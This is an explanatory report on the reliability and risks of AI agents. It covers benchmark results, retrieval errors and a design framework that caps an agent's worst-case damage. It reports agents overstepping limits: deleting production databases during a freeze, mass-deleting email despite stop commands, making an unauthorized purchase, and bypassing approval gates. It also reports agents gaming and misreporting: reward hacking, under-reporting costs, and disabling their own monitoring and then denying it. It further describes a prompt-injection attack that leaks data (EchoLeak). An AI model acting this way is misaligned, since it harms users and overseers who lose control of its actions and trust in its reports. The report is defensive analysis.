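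Earlier studies found similar problems in other products. In 2024, Magesh and colleagues at Stanford reported that legal research tools from LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters gave false or unsupported information in between 17% and 33% of answers, although the companies had advertised retrieval as a solution to made-up answers. For a larger study by the European Broadcasting Union (EBU), *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), journalists from 22 public broadcasters in 18 countries assessed news answers from ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity. The EBU and BBC reported that 45% of the answers had at least one significant problem, and sourcing was the most common cause, at 31%. Major accuracy problems, including invented details and outdated information, appeared in 20% of answers. The assistants ran on 2025 models, so these scores are a baseline and don't describe current products.

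### Guessing when the search finds nothing

If the shop's index contains no policy on late parcels, the assistant should tell the customer that it couldn't find one. But language models often produce a plausible answer instead. Many tests encourage this because they give no credit for "I don't know" and no penalty for a wrong answer, so a model that always guesses scores higher.

Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* penalises wrong answers but not refusals. It also reports a "hallucination rate", which is the share of wrong answers among all responses that were not correct, including partial answers and refusals. A rate of 50% means that the model gave a wrong answer to half of the questions it failed to get right, not to half of all the questions.

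The leading models differ widely on this measure. In September 2026, Artificial Analysis reported that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had a rate of 51% at its highest effort setting, down from 92% for its predecessor. On the revised test, which Artificial Analysis launched in October, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon and Gemini 4 Argon had the lowest rates, at 4% each on certain settings. LFM3-1.7B, a tiny model, came third at 8%. A model can therefore achieve a low rate without broad knowledge if it tends to decline to answer when unsure.

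A model with broad knowledge can still often give a wrong answer instead of declining to answer. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 led the revised test with 79% of answers correct and a net score of 67, which is the percentage of correct answers minus the percentage of wrong ones. The model must therefore have answered about 12% of the questions wrongly, more than half of the 21% it did not get right. An operator who chose a model by its overall score would get the fewest gaps in knowledge but not the most reliable warning when the model reached one.

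The test measures what models can recall, and an assistant with the right page in its context has less need to guess. But when the search fails, the assistant is in much the same position as a model in the test. Users may not notice the difference, because a guess can be as fluent as a well-sourced answer.

### Harm through the person who relies on the answer

With a retrieval-and-respond agent, a person has a chance to stop each error before it has consequences. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) contrasts a journalist whom Microsoft's Bing chatbot pestered with declarations of love in 2023 with a company founder whose coding agent deleted a production database in 2025. The journalist could close the window, whereas the founder learned of the deletion only after it had happened.

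This protection depends on the person noticing that something is wrong. Wang and colleagues point to research showing that people who check automated recommendations gradually come to accept them without much scrutiny. Citations may make this worse, since Agnoli and colleagues cite findings that people trust AI answers more when they include citations, yet rarely compare an overview with its sources. A wrong answer that somebody trusts can cause as much damage as that person is able to do, which may be far more than the agent could do with its own tools.

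The best-known legal case began in November 2022, when Jake Moffatt's grandmother died and Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced fares for bereaved relatives. The chatbot answered that customers could buy a ticket at the normal price and apply for the reduction within 90 days. It also linked to a page with the airline's actual policy, which ruled out applications after travel. Moffatt bought the tickets, and Air Canada refused the reduction.

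Air Canada argued before British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. The tribunal rejected this in February 2024, holding that the airline was responsible for everything on its website and that Moffatt had no reason to trust one part of the site less than another. It awarded C$650.88 in damages, plus interest and fees. The chatbot may not have used a language model, since the conversation took place before the release of ChatGPT and Air Canada gave the tribunal no information about how the chatbot worked. Either way, the false answer cost money only because a customer relied on it, and the correct page one click away did not prevent the loss.

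Professional readers can also pass on an error. In 2025, the consulting firm Deloitte delivered a report to Australia's employment department on the system that automatically penalises welfare recipients who miss their obligations. The contract was worth about A$440,000. After the department published the report, Christopher Rudge, a researcher at the University of Sydney, noticed that it cited academic works that did not exist. It also contained an invented quotation from a court judgment. Deloitte issued a corrected version that October, disclosed that it had used an OpenAI model in preparing it, and agreed to repay the last instalment of its fee. The department said the report's substance and recommendations had not changed.

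In this case, the errors got past the firm that wrote the report and the client that paid for it. The person who caught them knew the field well enough to recognise that a listed book did not exist. The direct loss was part of a fee. A false statement about the law in the same report could have mattered much more, because officials might have relied on it when deciding how to treat people on benefits.

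Sometimes no employee reads the answer before it reaches a customer. In April 2025, users of the coding tool Cursor found that logging in on one computer logged them out on another. An AI support agent that signed its emails "Sam" told a customer that this was expected under a new policy allowing one device per subscription. Cursor had no such policy, and the logouts came from a technical fault. The customer posted the reply online, and other users announced they were cancelling their subscriptions. Michael Truell, a co-founder, apologised and said the company would label AI-written support emails.

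Cursor customers believed the agent's email and cancelled their subscriptions, so the agent didn't need access to their accounts to lose the company customers. The person who relies on a wrong answer is also not always the one it harms most. Moffatt lost money by believing the chatbot, but much of the harm from the Cursor error fell on the company that had deployed the agent.

*The Agent Incident Registry* (Kumar, HN and colleagues, 2026) contains 36 records in which a person acted on an AI system's output. Of these, 31 involve realized harm, although people seldom report a wrong answer that had no consequences.

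### One error repeated to many users

A loss of C$650 is small, but a chatbot may give the same answer to thousands of people. The expected total loss is the number of answers multiplied by the share that are wrong, the share of wrong answers that somebody relies on, and the average loss each time. Suppose an airline's chatbot answers 100,000 questions about refunds and gets 1% of them wrong. If one in five of the misinformed customers loses C$650, the total loss is C$130,000.

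A chatbot that retrieves an outdated policy can repeat the same error to everyone who asks until somebody notices, whereas the mistakes of human staff tend to differ from one employee to the next. The chatbot's error is also easier to fix, because replacing one page may correct every later answer. The total damage therefore depends heavily on how quickly someone reports the error. Cursor's customers exposed the false policy quickly by sharing their experiences in public, but a bereaved traveller who assumes that the airline has refused a claim may never report anything.

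Google's overviews have more than 2 billion users, according to a company figure cited by Xu and colleagues. In their sample, 58% of the overviews contained at least one claim that the cited pages did not support. Most of these claims concerned sport and entertainment, where a mistake usually does little harm, and the researchers did not measure what users did with them. But with so many users, even a rare error on a serious subject can reach many people. If an overview gives patients the wrong interval for a blood test, some of the resulting injuries may be permanent, and correcting the answer later would not help those patients.

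A false policy that misleads 200 customers is a more severe failure than one that misleads a single customer. A record that counts each conversation separately shows the larger failure as 200 minor ones. A company that judges its chatbot by the worst single conversation will miss this kind of harm.

### When a read-only assistant can send data out

In all these cases, a person could have stopped the harm by doubting the answer. No one has that chance if the assistant can send information to an outsider on its own.

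Retrieval makes this possible because it exposes the assistant to prompt injection. An attacker only has to plant instructions where the assistant will retrieve them, and doesn't need to talk to the assistant or break into the computer it runs on. Developers can train models to ignore such instructions and add filters to catch them, but neither method works every time.

The damage an injection can do depends on what else the assistant can access. If it can only search public pages and show its answer on the screen, a dishonest seller might plant text that makes it recommend the seller's product, but the user can still decide not to buy. If the assistant can also read private email and send data out, a combination the Model Context Protocol's maintainers warn about, an injection can make it leak data while it is preparing its answer, before the user has seen anything to question.

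Security researchers demonstrated this in June 2025 with a flaw named EchoLeak in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that answers questions from a company's emails, files and chats. Kumar and colleagues describe how a specially written email could make Copilot send confidential data out of the company when an employee asked an ordinary question that led it to retrieve the email. The employee did not have to click on the email. Microsoft fixed the flaw, and Kumar and colleagues record it as a demonstration rather than realized harm because nobody documented harm to a customer.

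EchoLeak did not require a tool that could delete, buy or change anything. Yet one leaked message can expose an entire company's affairs, and nobody can undo the leak. Kumar and colleagues say the agent acted if the system makes a request that leaks data without a human choosing to make it. This seems right, since no person took the action.

An agent that can only read can therefore still send information out, which the usual division between reading and writing misses. Even fetching a web page sends a request to whoever runs the site, and that request can carry information. To keep the shop's assistant within the lowest level, its developer could deny it access to private customer data whenever it reads untrusted text, or block every way it could send data to outsiders. Telling the model to ignore suspicious emails would be a much weaker limit, because it relies on the model's judgement,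 which the attacker is trying to mislead.

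## Bounded action: fixed tools, limits and the failures that remain

If the online shop lets its assistant issue refunds, an employee no longer reads each answer before money leaves the account. The shop can still cap the total the assistant pays out, because a bounded-action agent acts only through tools that developers have written for it.

The list of tools is usually short. In *VAmoS Bench* (2026), Meyer, Shayegan and colleagues test voice agents that answer the phone for a fictional bank. These agents have five tools and can freeze, cancel, replace or activate a credit card. τ-bench (2024), a widely used test of customer service agents, includes an online shop with 15 tools and an airline with 13. According to *CAST* (2026), a paper on training such agents, seven of the shop's tools and six of the airline's can change records.

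### How a request becomes a checked action

When the model calls a tool, it fills in details called arguments, each of which has a type. A refund tool might require an order number in the shop's format, an amount in dollars and a reason from a list of five. If the model leaves out the amount or invents a sixth reason, the software rejects the call before anything happens. But type checks only catch malformed calls, so a correctly formatted order number passes even if it belongs to the wrong customer.

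The tool's own code must therefore also check permissions, such as whether the order belongs to this customer and whether the amount is within the limit. If the call passes, the code makes the change and returns a result. Otherwise, it returns a refusal and a reason, which the model can use to choose its next step.

*CRM-Agent-Bench* (Banerjee, Lan and Cao, 2026), a test from the software company Salesforce, includes an example that went well. A simulated customer asked an agent to transfer $1,000 between two accounts. The agent found a balance of $180 and called a validation tool, which rejected the transfer for insufficient funds. When the agent reported this, the customer corrected the amount to $50. The agent validated the new amount and then called a second tool to make the transfer.

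In a design like this, the model could call the transfer tool without first calling the validation tool, so the bank is protected only if the transfer tool also runs the validation check.

### What makes an agent bounded

An agent is bounded if someone can describe in advance every state its actions could bring about. That description depends on the agent's tools, its permissions and its run limit, the maximum number of calls it can make before it has to stop.

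Let R(0) contain only the state of the shop's records at the start. R(n+1) then contains everything in R(n), plus every state that one permitted call could produce from a state in R(n). After a run limit of N calls, R(N) is the full set of states the agent can reach. If L(s) is the loss in state s, the worst case is:

W = the largest value of L(s) for any s in R(N)

A description such as "refunds of between $0 and $200 to this customer" is enough to specify R(N) without listing every item. It may include some states that the agent can't actually reach, because these can make W too high but never too low.

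This definition does not include the model, so the bound is the same whether the model is excellent, confused or acting on an attacker's instructions, provided that the code enforcing the limits works. The bound depends on the agent's reach through its tools and permissions, and on its autonomy through N, if the run limit marks the point at which a person can step in.

The limits cover only what the agent does through its tools. The agent also writes free text to customers, and the limits don't control what customers do after reading it. A bounded-action agent can invent a policy, as Cursor's support agent did, so the worst case includes harm from wrong answers as well as wrong actions.

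### The worst day of a refund agent

Suppose the shop has 10,000 customers, each with 20 past orders of $120. The refund tool accepts each order once, limits refunds to $50 each and $200 per day, and can access only one customer's record. The harness stops the agent after 1,000 calls a day.

With every limit in place, the agent can refund at most $200, because of the daily cap. Without that cap, it could refund all 20 of the customer's orders at $50 each, or $1,000. The table shows what happens when the shop removes limits. Each figure is for an agent that uses all its calls for that one kind of damage.

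| Limits removed | Most it can refund in a day | Most customers whose records it can read |
|---|---|---|
| None | $200 | 1 |
| Cap per refund | $200 | 1 |
| Daily cap | $1,000 | 1 |
| Single-record access | $200 | 1,000 |
| Cap per refund and daily cap | $2,400 | 1 |
| Daily cap and single-record access | $50,000 | 1,000 |
| All three | $120,000 | 1,000 |

Removing the cap per refund does not change the most the shop can lose in a day while the daily cap holds, although a single mistake could then cost $120 instead of $50. Single-record access also seems to do nothing to protect the shop's money while the daily cap holds, but without that cap it limits the loss to $1,000 instead of $50,000. A shop that tested its limits by removing one at a time might wrongly conclude that these two were unnecessary. If the run limit were also removed, the agent could refund every order the shop had ever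 taken, for $24 million.

The example also shows that supervision matters most when other limits are missing. Suppose an employee reviews the refunds after every 100 calls and can stop the agent. Without the daily cap and the single-record restriction, the possible loss before the first review is $5,000, compared with $50,000 if nobody reviews the refunds. With all the limits in place, the worst case is $200 with or without the review.

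The shop must also specify what a cap applies to. If it starts a separate agent for each of 300 customers in one day, and each agent has its own $200 cap, the shop could lose up to $60,000 that day. A single $200 cap shared by all the agents would limit the loss to $200, but honest customers would soon have to wait for an employee. Any low cap causes such delays, since an agent that may pay only $50 cannot give a customer the $120 they are owed.

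### Mistakes that stay inside the limits

An agent can make many mistakes without exceeding any limit. *CRM-Agent-Bench* is useful for studying them because it checks what an agent did as well as what it told the customer. Its 555 tasks cover nine areas of business, such as retail, travel and payments. For each task, a program resets a set of invented records and a language model plays the customer. The test then checks the parts of the agent's work that matter for that task, which can include its tool calls, their arguments and order, the final records and its replies.

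Sometimes the agent makes a valid call to the wrong tool. In a task from *τ-Knowledge* (2026), by Shi, Zytek and colleagues, a customer who has lost a wallet asks a bank's agent to freeze a card. The bank's rules for that card and the card's transaction history require the agent to cancel it instead, so an agent that does what the customer asks makes a mistake.

More often, the agent fails to do something it should. Banerjee and colleagues found 650 runs in which the agent's replies were satisfactory but the task still failed. In 508 of them, the agent left out a required operation or didn't repeat it often enough. The customer may believe a refund is on its way when no one has issued it. The error does little damage at first, but it can remain hidden until the customer complains.

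Wrong arguments appeared in 399 of the same 650 runs (one run could contain several errors). A tool can reject an amount that is too large, but it can't detect that the model entered $50 when the customer asked for $15.

An agent can also carry out the right action on the wrong record. In the test, only three of the 650 runs changed a record that the task had marked as protected, but only 45 of the 555 tasks included a check for this. Wang and colleagues describe a real case in which an agent trying out a booking system removed another member from a waiting list and could not restore the person's place. A developer can prevent most errors of this kind by having the tool take the customer's identity from the login rather than from the model.

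Some tool calls are technically possible but break a stated company rule. Across the 165 tasks with an explicit prohibition, agents broke at least one prohibition in about 9% of runs. Nemotron Super had the best record, following the prohibitions in 95% of these tasks, but it completed only 59% of them correctly. An agent can follow a prohibition by doing very little, so having few violations does not show that it understands the rules. If a rule is simple enough to write in code, such as a 30-day limit on returns, the refund tool can enforce it every time.

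Repetition can turn a correct action into a harmful one. In one run, an agent using Claude Sonnet 4.6 processed a $15.50 payment and awarded 155 loyalty points. The simulated customer then pressed it for timestamps and identifiers that the tools had not returned. The agent wrongly said it had made up the earlier result and ran the whole checkout again. Its replies, the required actions and their order passed the test's checks. Only the final balance of 310 points revealed the second transaction.

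The same can happen without pressure from a customer. If a connection fails after a payment goes through but before the confirmation arrives, the agent receives only a timeout error and may try again. Payment systems usually prevent a duplicate payment with an idempotency key, a code that identifies the intended payment, so that a second request with the same key has no further effect. The harness has to tie the key to the order, because if it generates a new key for each call, the second payment will go through.

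Limiting how many times an agent can run each tool also helps. In another test run, an agent tried to log a customer in 18 times with a PIN the simulated customer had invented. It had already found the order status the customer wanted, but it never reported it. Repeated logins do little harm, but Wang and colleagues describe a more expensive case in Australia, where a telecommunications company's agent kept sending out field technicians by mistake and staff could not stop it at first. A limit of one visit per fault would have kept the cost down.

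### An unrequested purchase and a generous shopkeeper

The Washington Post's *I let ChatGPT's new 'agent' manage my life* (2025) describes how, in February 2025, the journalist Geoffrey Fowler asked OpenAI's browsing agent, Operator, to find the cheapest dozen eggs that a shop would deliver. Fowler had logged the agent in to grocery delivery services, which gave it access to the payment cards saved there. Operator found eggs for $5.99 at a shop with a $20 minimum order, then switched to another service, Instacart, and bought a dozen for $13.19. Delivery, service and other charges brought the total to $31.43, but Operator reported it as $19.68. Fowler learned of the purchase from a credit card alert.

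OpenAI's safeguards were supposed to make Operator ask for confirmation before any purchase. The company said the agent had made a mistake and fallen short of those safeguards. Fowler had asked only for a search, so the agent was able to do much more than it was authorized to do.

Operator could use every action that a mouse and keyboard allow, as OpenAI's *Introducing Operator* explains, so it was not a bounded-action agent. It could have bought anything the saved cards could cover, and the loss was small because it happened to stop at one box of eggs. A price-comparison tool with no checkout function could not have made the purchase, and a prepaid card with $20 on it would have been declined.

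People can also persuade an agent to misuse tools it is allowed to use. Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) describes how a version of Claude, nicknamed Claudius, ran a small shop in the company's San Francisco office. Employees goaded it into selling goods, especially tungsten cubes, at a substantial loss.

The Wall Street Journal later tried a similar agent in its newsroom. It started with $1,000 and was later allowed to place orders of up to $80, according to Briefly's *Anthropic's Advanced New AI Tries to Run Vending Machine, Goes Bankrupt*. The agent resisted unsuitable requests at first, but became more compliant after the newspaper opened the chat to about 70 journalists, one of whom needed 140 messages to talk it into a giveaway. Wang and colleagues report that over three weeks it cut prices to zero, gave away stock and bought a live fish, until the venture went broke. OECD's *AI-Run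 Vending Machines Suffer Financial Losses and Manipulation in Real-World Trials* (2025) puts the losses from Project Vend at more than $1,000.

The $80 limit could not prevent this, because 13 orders at the limit cost more than the starting balance. The limit also covered only the agent's purchases, not its prices. A pricing tool that rejected any price below cost would have blocked the giveaways, however persuasive the customers were.

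The case also shows why the worst case is worth calculating even if random errors would almost never add up to it. Customers who gain from an agent's mistakes will keep looking for more. Anthropic's own shop became profitable with newer models and better tools, but The Decoder's *Anthropic's AI store makes money while debating eternal transcendence* reports that manipulation remained a problem.

### How reliable customer service agents are

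In *CRM-Agent-Bench*, published on 2 December 2026, 16 systems each completed between 64% and 84% of tasks correctly. Gemini 3.8 Flash came first and Claude Opus 5 second. Customer support was the hardest area for every system, with an average score of 56%. The test did not include the newest models, such as GPT-6.2 Astra or Claude Fable 5.2, so the best current agents may do better.

A company also needs to know whether an agent will handle the same request correctly every time. Researchers measure this with pass^k, the probability that an agent succeeds in all k attempts at a task. If the agent succeeds c times in n trials, the estimate for that task is the number of ways to choose k of the c successes, divided by the number of ways to choose k of the n trials. The benchmark's score is the average over all tasks.

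Gemini 3.8 Flash averaged 85.5% over three rounds of *CRM-Agent-Bench* and completed 78.2% of the tasks in all three. If its failures had been random and spread evenly across tasks, it would have completed only about 63% in all three, so its failures tended to fall on the same tasks. This is fairly good news for an operator, who can find the types of request the agent handles badly and send them to employees.

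Smaller models can be much less consistent. *LOGIGEN* (2026) reports that a model with 32 billion parameters completed 81.6% of the retail tasks in τ²-bench, the successor to τ-bench, on a single attempt, but only 56.1% in all four attempts.

Scores are lower when the agent has to work out the company's rules from its documents. The banking test in *τ-Knowledge* has 97 tasks and 698 documents, and each task requires between one and 33 tool calls. In March 2026, Shi and colleagues reported that the best system completed 25.5% of the tasks on one attempt, and that no system completed more than 13.4% in all four attempts. Finding the right documents was only part of the difficulty, because the best score was still 39.7% when the researchers put the necessary documents into the context.

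Models have improved considerably since then, but the best agent listed on Artificial Analysis' *τ³-Banking Benchmark* still fails almost half of the tasks. Qwen3.8 Max is now in first place with 51.3%, just ahead of Grok 4.6 and Muse Spark 1.3. No model from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google is in the top three, possibly because Artificial Analysis has not yet tested their newest models.

Newer models are good at completing tasks in office software but still break rules. Artificial Analysis' *AutomationBench-AA* tests agents in simulated business applications. Gemini 4 Neon completes 94% of the objectives if violations are ignored and 79.3% if they are counted. Old, small models such as Gemma 3 27B have the fewest violations. As with Nemotron Super, this may be because they do less.

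These scores measure how often agents fail but give little information about how severe the failures are. A refund that never arrived and a payment to a stranger would each count as one failed task.

### The limits that keep an agent bounded

A narrow tool does one job and leaves the model few choices. The shop could give its agent a tool that accepts any database command, or one that refunds a single order and fills in the command itself. The narrow version takes more work to build, and the developer has to add a new tool whenever the agent needs a new ability. But a narrow tool can also limit how much the agent does. Wang and colleagues describe a financial firm whose agent exported 45,000 customer records after someone phrased the request as routine administration. An export tool limited to ten records per day would have made the same deception far less damaging.

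An allow-list limits the agent to the items on it, such as three web addresses, the customer's email address or a handful of suppliers. Spending caps work best outside the agent, for example at the bank or payment company, where a mistake in the harness can't remove them.

Least privilege means giving an agent only the access that its current task requires. In the agent that Banerjee and colleagues built for their test, a model reads each customer message and selects a group of tools, and the agent can use only that group for its reply. This reduces the number of wrong tools it could pick. But looking up a balance and making a payment belong to the same group, so an agent that only needs to look up a balance can also make a payment. The model can also select the wrong group, so a worst-case calculation has to include every tool in every group.

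Two further limits apply to the computer the agent works on. An isolated workspace contains only copies of the files the agent needs, so errors stay inside it. A restricted outbound network lets the agent contact only approved addresses. The network restriction matters most for private data, since a spending cap does not prevent a leak. Both limits depend on software that may have flaws. According to Scientific American, OpenAI models found and exploited weaknesses in the company's testing environment.

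Backups and approval gates can also reduce the damage, but neither shortens the list of things that the agent's tools can do.

### How an agent stops being bounded

Adding one tool can turn a bounded agent into an open-domain one. Suppose the refund agent has six tools and a developer adds a seventh, a shell, so that it can sort a spreadsheet. The shell accepts any command, so nobody can list the effects of every program the agent might write. The agent may still be bounded if the shell runs in an isolated workspace with no credentials and no network, because the worst it can do there is ruin disposable copies and return a bad spreadsheet. If the workspace also holds the shop's database password, the agent is open-domain.

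Companies have a good reason to add a shell anyway. *Terminal Agents Suffice for Enterprise Automation* (2026) compares agents that use fixed tools with agents that type shell commands in a terminal. The tasks came from ServiceNow, a system that companies use to manage office requests. The researchers calculated how often an agent would succeed on all of ten different examples of the same type of task. The fixed-tool agent scored 0% with each of the four models. The terminal agent reached 69.4% for catalogue requests and 55.0% for creating forms, but it also scored 0% wherever it had to read or calculate a displayed value. A manager who looks only at these results would choose the terminal and might not notice that the worst possible failure had changed.

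Tools that are safe separately can be dangerous in sequence. Suppose the refund tool rejects any amount above the price of the order, the shop has no other cap, and a second tool lets the agent correct pricing errors. The agent could raise the price of a $120 order to $5,000 and then refund $5,000, and each call would pass its own checks. A developer who reviews each tool by itself will miss such chains. Su and colleagues list irreversible chains of tool calls among the dangers of autonomous agents. The definition of W covers these chains because it includes every state that a series of calls can reach.

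The visible list of tools may also be incomplete. In the banking test from *τ-Knowledge*, the agent starts with 14 tools and can unlock another 51 by finding their names in the bank's documents, so the bank would have to calculate its worst case from all 65. Similarly, a real company's manual may explain how to use a system that nobody mentioned to the agent.

Credentials are a less visible problem. A tool with a modest description may use a password or access token that permits much more. Wang and colleagues describe a coding agent that deleted the production database of a company called PocketOS, using a token that was issued for managing internet domains but could also delete production data. In another case, Amazon's Kiro agent inherited an engineer's elevated access, which let it bypass the usual requirement for a second person's approval. Both were coding agents with wide reach, but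 a refund tool that connects to the database as an administrator has the same weakness. If an attacker or a software error gets past the tool's checks, only the permissions of the administrator's account limit the damage.

A rule in the agent's instructions, such as "never refund more than $50", may well make large refunds less frequent, but it does not restore a lost bound. When calculating the worst case, the shop should assume that the agent will break the rule.

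## Open-domain action: general tools, long tasks and actions beyond the request

Written rules matter far more for an open-domain agent than for a refund agent, because no developer can check in code everything the agent's tools could do. If the online shop wants an agent to resolve a late order by whatever method works, it has to give the agent general tools, such as a shell, a browser signed in to the shop's accounts and a set of stored passwords. Many of these agents also keep a memory between tasks and can start further agents to share the work. How they use these tools and abilities depends largely on what the model infers from a short request.

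### What general tools change

A refund tool can reject any amount above $50, but a shell will run a disastrous deletion just as it runs a useful one, because both are valid commands. Wang and colleagues describe how Google's coding agent Antigravity deleted an entire drive partition while clearing one project's cache. The command bypassed the recycle bin, and attempts to recover the files mostly failed.

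A long task also leaves the agent to choose its own intermediate goals. Suppose the shop asks its agent to get a replacement parcel to a customer by Friday, and the carrier's website rejects the saved password. The agent could ask an employee for help, reset the password through the shop's mailbox, search the shop's files for another login, or open an account with a different carrier. Nobody at the shop foresaw this, so nobody wrote down which responses were acceptable. Asking an employee is the safest choice but also the most likely to miss the deadline.

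As the task goes on, the agent relies more and more on its own record of what has happened. If it notes "replacement dispatched" after submitting a form that failed, it will treat the dispatch as done in later steps. An agent with a lasting memory may carry the false note into other tasks.

Errors can also spread between agents that share work. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran 17 experiments with 20,111 agents based on six leading models to test for reward hacking, which means passing an automated check by cheating on the task. When agents were told that any work passing the visible tests would be accepted, 33% cheated in the first round, before they could see any teammate's work. Of the agents that saw a teammate's accepted cheat, 94% cheated. In networks of 256 agents, 44% of agents with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2%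 of the rest.

Rejecting the cheat did little to prevent cheating. Most agents copied a cheat even when it was labeled "rejected", and 34% cheated after an AI reviewer had rejected a cheat. A company running several agents on one project would therefore do better to remove a bad solution from their shared record than to leave it with a warning.

### Widening the task

OpenClaw is open-source software for running a personal agent with access to its owner's files and accounts. An agent built on it, whose task was to contribute code, submitted a change to an open-source project. A volunteer maintainer rejected the change because an AI had written it. According to Wang and colleagues, the agent then searched for information about the maintainer and published a post accusing him of discriminatory gatekeeping.

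The agent plausibly treated the rejection as an obstacle to its goal and targeted the maintainer's reputation to remove it. The owner's settings may also have contributed, since OpenClaw users can write a standing description of how their agent should behave. In either case, the agent needed only a search tool and somewhere to publish, and a developer reviewing those tools would have had little reason to object to them. The owner can delete such a post, but that does not undo its effect on people who have already read it.

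Most cases in which an agent goes beyond the request are less dramatic. Mittal, Neville and colleagues (2026) collected complaints from Reddit in *Babysitting AI Agents*. One user complained that an agent rewrote sections of a piece of writing when the user wanted only recommendations.

A benchmark can measure how often an agent exceeds its task. Complaints can't, because users may not notice and nobody counts the tasks that went well. *SWE-MISBEHAVIOR* (Do, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) contains about 7,400 tasks built from 115 real code repositories. In some, a coding agent has to write a missing function. In others, it has to delete, add or move files, or to run or test existing code. The benchmark checks for 11 kinds of misbehaviour, mostly by comparing the files before and after the run, though for four kinds a language model judges the agent's logs.

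The table shows some of the results for Claude Code running Claude Sonnet 4.5, as percentages of runs.

| Outcome | Writing functions | Managing files | Running and testing code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Did not achieve the task | 1.0% | 2.0% | 0.5% |
| Created files nobody requested | 4.7% | 2.0% | 79.0% |
| Modified unrelated files | 1.0% | 8.0% | 8.5% |
| Deleted files without a request | 0% | 12.0% | 0% |
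| Changed the computer's setup unnecessarily | 9.8% | 11.0% | 28.0% |

In the last column, the agent would score almost perfectly on a test that checked only whether it finished, although it left unrequested files behind in most of those runs. The first row is the least certain because the judging model agreed with human annotators on only 72% of a sample when assessing whether an agent had achieved its task.

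Other agents did worse on some measures. GPT-5 in the OpenHands framework altered the existing description of a function in 59.3% of the writing tasks, when it should only have filled in the missing code. In smolagents, another framework, GPT-5 deleted files without a request in 24.0% of the file tasks. The highest figure, 98.5%, was for Gemini 2.5 Flash in the Agno framework reading the wrong files before acting. This figure is hard to interpret because it counts both skipping a necessary file and opening an unnecessary one.

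These rates give little information about severity. A leftover test script takes a few seconds to remove, and version control can usually restore a deleted source file. The models also date from 2025, so current ones may keep to their tasks better.

The comparison between frameworks is more useful for separating reach from other causes. Both frameworks ran the same model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, so the difference in their results must come from the frameworks. OpenHands modified unrelated files in 15.2% of runs and smolagents in 5.3%. OpenHands made unnecessary changes to the computer's setup in 26.2% of runs and smolagents in 6.5%. The researchers credibly traced the difference to OpenHands' file tool, which combines reading and writing and keeps its write access even when a task only requires reading.

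Their attempts to fix the problem support this explanation. Adding written rules about staying within the task barely changed the average misbehaviour rate, from 12.8% to 13.0% in smolagents and from 18.2% to 17.0% in OpenHands. A system that combined such rules with a few narrow tools chosen for each task lowered the averages to 6.1% and 12.3%. Do and colleagues explain that the improvement in OpenHands was limited because the agent could still make unrequested changes through its general file editor and shell. Adding narrow tools therefore doesn't fully prevent such changes unless developers also remove the general ones.

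### Losing an instruction as the context is compressed

In February 2026, Summer Yue, who works on AI alignment at Meta, asked an OpenClaw agent to go through an email inbox and suggest what to delete, but to take no action without approval. The agent began deleting messages in bulk. Wang and colleagues report that it continued despite repeated commands to stop.

According to Yue, the inbox was large enough to trigger compression of the agent's context, and the original instruction was lost in the process. A summary of several hundred emails and tool results can easily omit one sentence from the start of the conversation, especially if nothing marks it as a permanent restriction. The model then continues with the task of clearing the inbox, but its context no longer includes the instruction to wait.

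This failure depends on the length of the task. Yue had tried the agent on a smaller inbox, where it worked well. A short trial would not normally reveal the problem because the context never fills up, so an owner could test an agent carefully and still be surprised the first time it handles a real workload.

Developers can reduce the risk by putting restrictions in the standing instructions, which a harness can add again after each compression. An approval gate on deletions is safer because it works even if the restriction is no longer in the model's context.

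### Acting against an explicit freeze

An agent can also violate an instruction it still has. In July 2025, a company founder was building software with an agent from Replit, which offers online coding tools. The founder had declared a freeze on changes and repeated it several times, but the agent ran destructive commands on the live system and deleted the production database. Wang and colleagues quote the agent's own account that it had acted "without permission during an active code and action freeze".

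The agent could describe the freeze afterwards, which suggests that the instruction was still in its context, unlike Yue's. An instruction is one influence on a model's next output, along with the rest of the conversation, the latest error message and the model's training. The model usually follows the instruction, but isn't guaranteed to. If the agent's database account had been read-only during the freeze, the database would have rejected the deletion.

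*Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, 2026) measured how much a written prohibition helps by testing 22 models on 23 cybersecurity challenges, each under three sets of instructions. Without any prohibition, models tried to cheat in 33.0% of runs, for example by searching for published solutions. When the instructions listed the forbidden behaviours and warned that cheating meant automatic failure, the rate fell to 8.5%. Eight models still passed challenges by cheating, and four models cheated more under instructions intended to prevent it.

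Cheating on a security exercise is very different from deleting a company's records, so the same percentages may not apply to a freeze. A prohibition would probably still reduce violations without eliminating them. In the exercise, it removed about three-quarters of the cheating and took almost no effort to add, so a prohibition is well worth writing, but it does not replace a limit in code.

### Working around a blocked route

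Kouremetis also found that the prohibitions changed how models cheated. The models searched the web less and probed the test's own infrastructure more. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026), a review from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, gives a similar example. When the developers of the Qwen models blocked certain actions on GitHub, a site where programmers share code, agents tried other commands to get around the block.

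The agent loop helps explain this persistence. A missing file and a deliberate refusal can both reach the model as a line of error text, and trying another command is often the right response to a missing file. Users value coding agents partly because they keep working when they hit errors. This becomes a problem when an agent treats a restriction as another error to overcome, and an agent with a shell usually has many alternatives to try.

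Wang and colleagues report that Amazon's Kiro agent bypassed the requirement for a second person's approval and took an Amazon cloud service in mainland China offline for about 13 hours. The people who lost the service had never used the agent.

OpenAI's own agents have also gone beyond their authorization. By 16 October 2026, the company had published 19 cases of misbehaviour, most from May or June, according to Fortune's *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents...* (October 2026). In the best-known case, an OpenAI agent breached a data portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, in June. The government did not learn of the breach until September. Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (November 2026) reports that the prime minister considered the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable".

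In two other cases, the cause was closer to widening. ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (October 2026) describes agents that took routine instructions as permission to weaken the company's safety monitoring. One then falsely denied doing so. OpenAI suggested that the agents might simply have been too persistent, but said it had no satisfying explanation.

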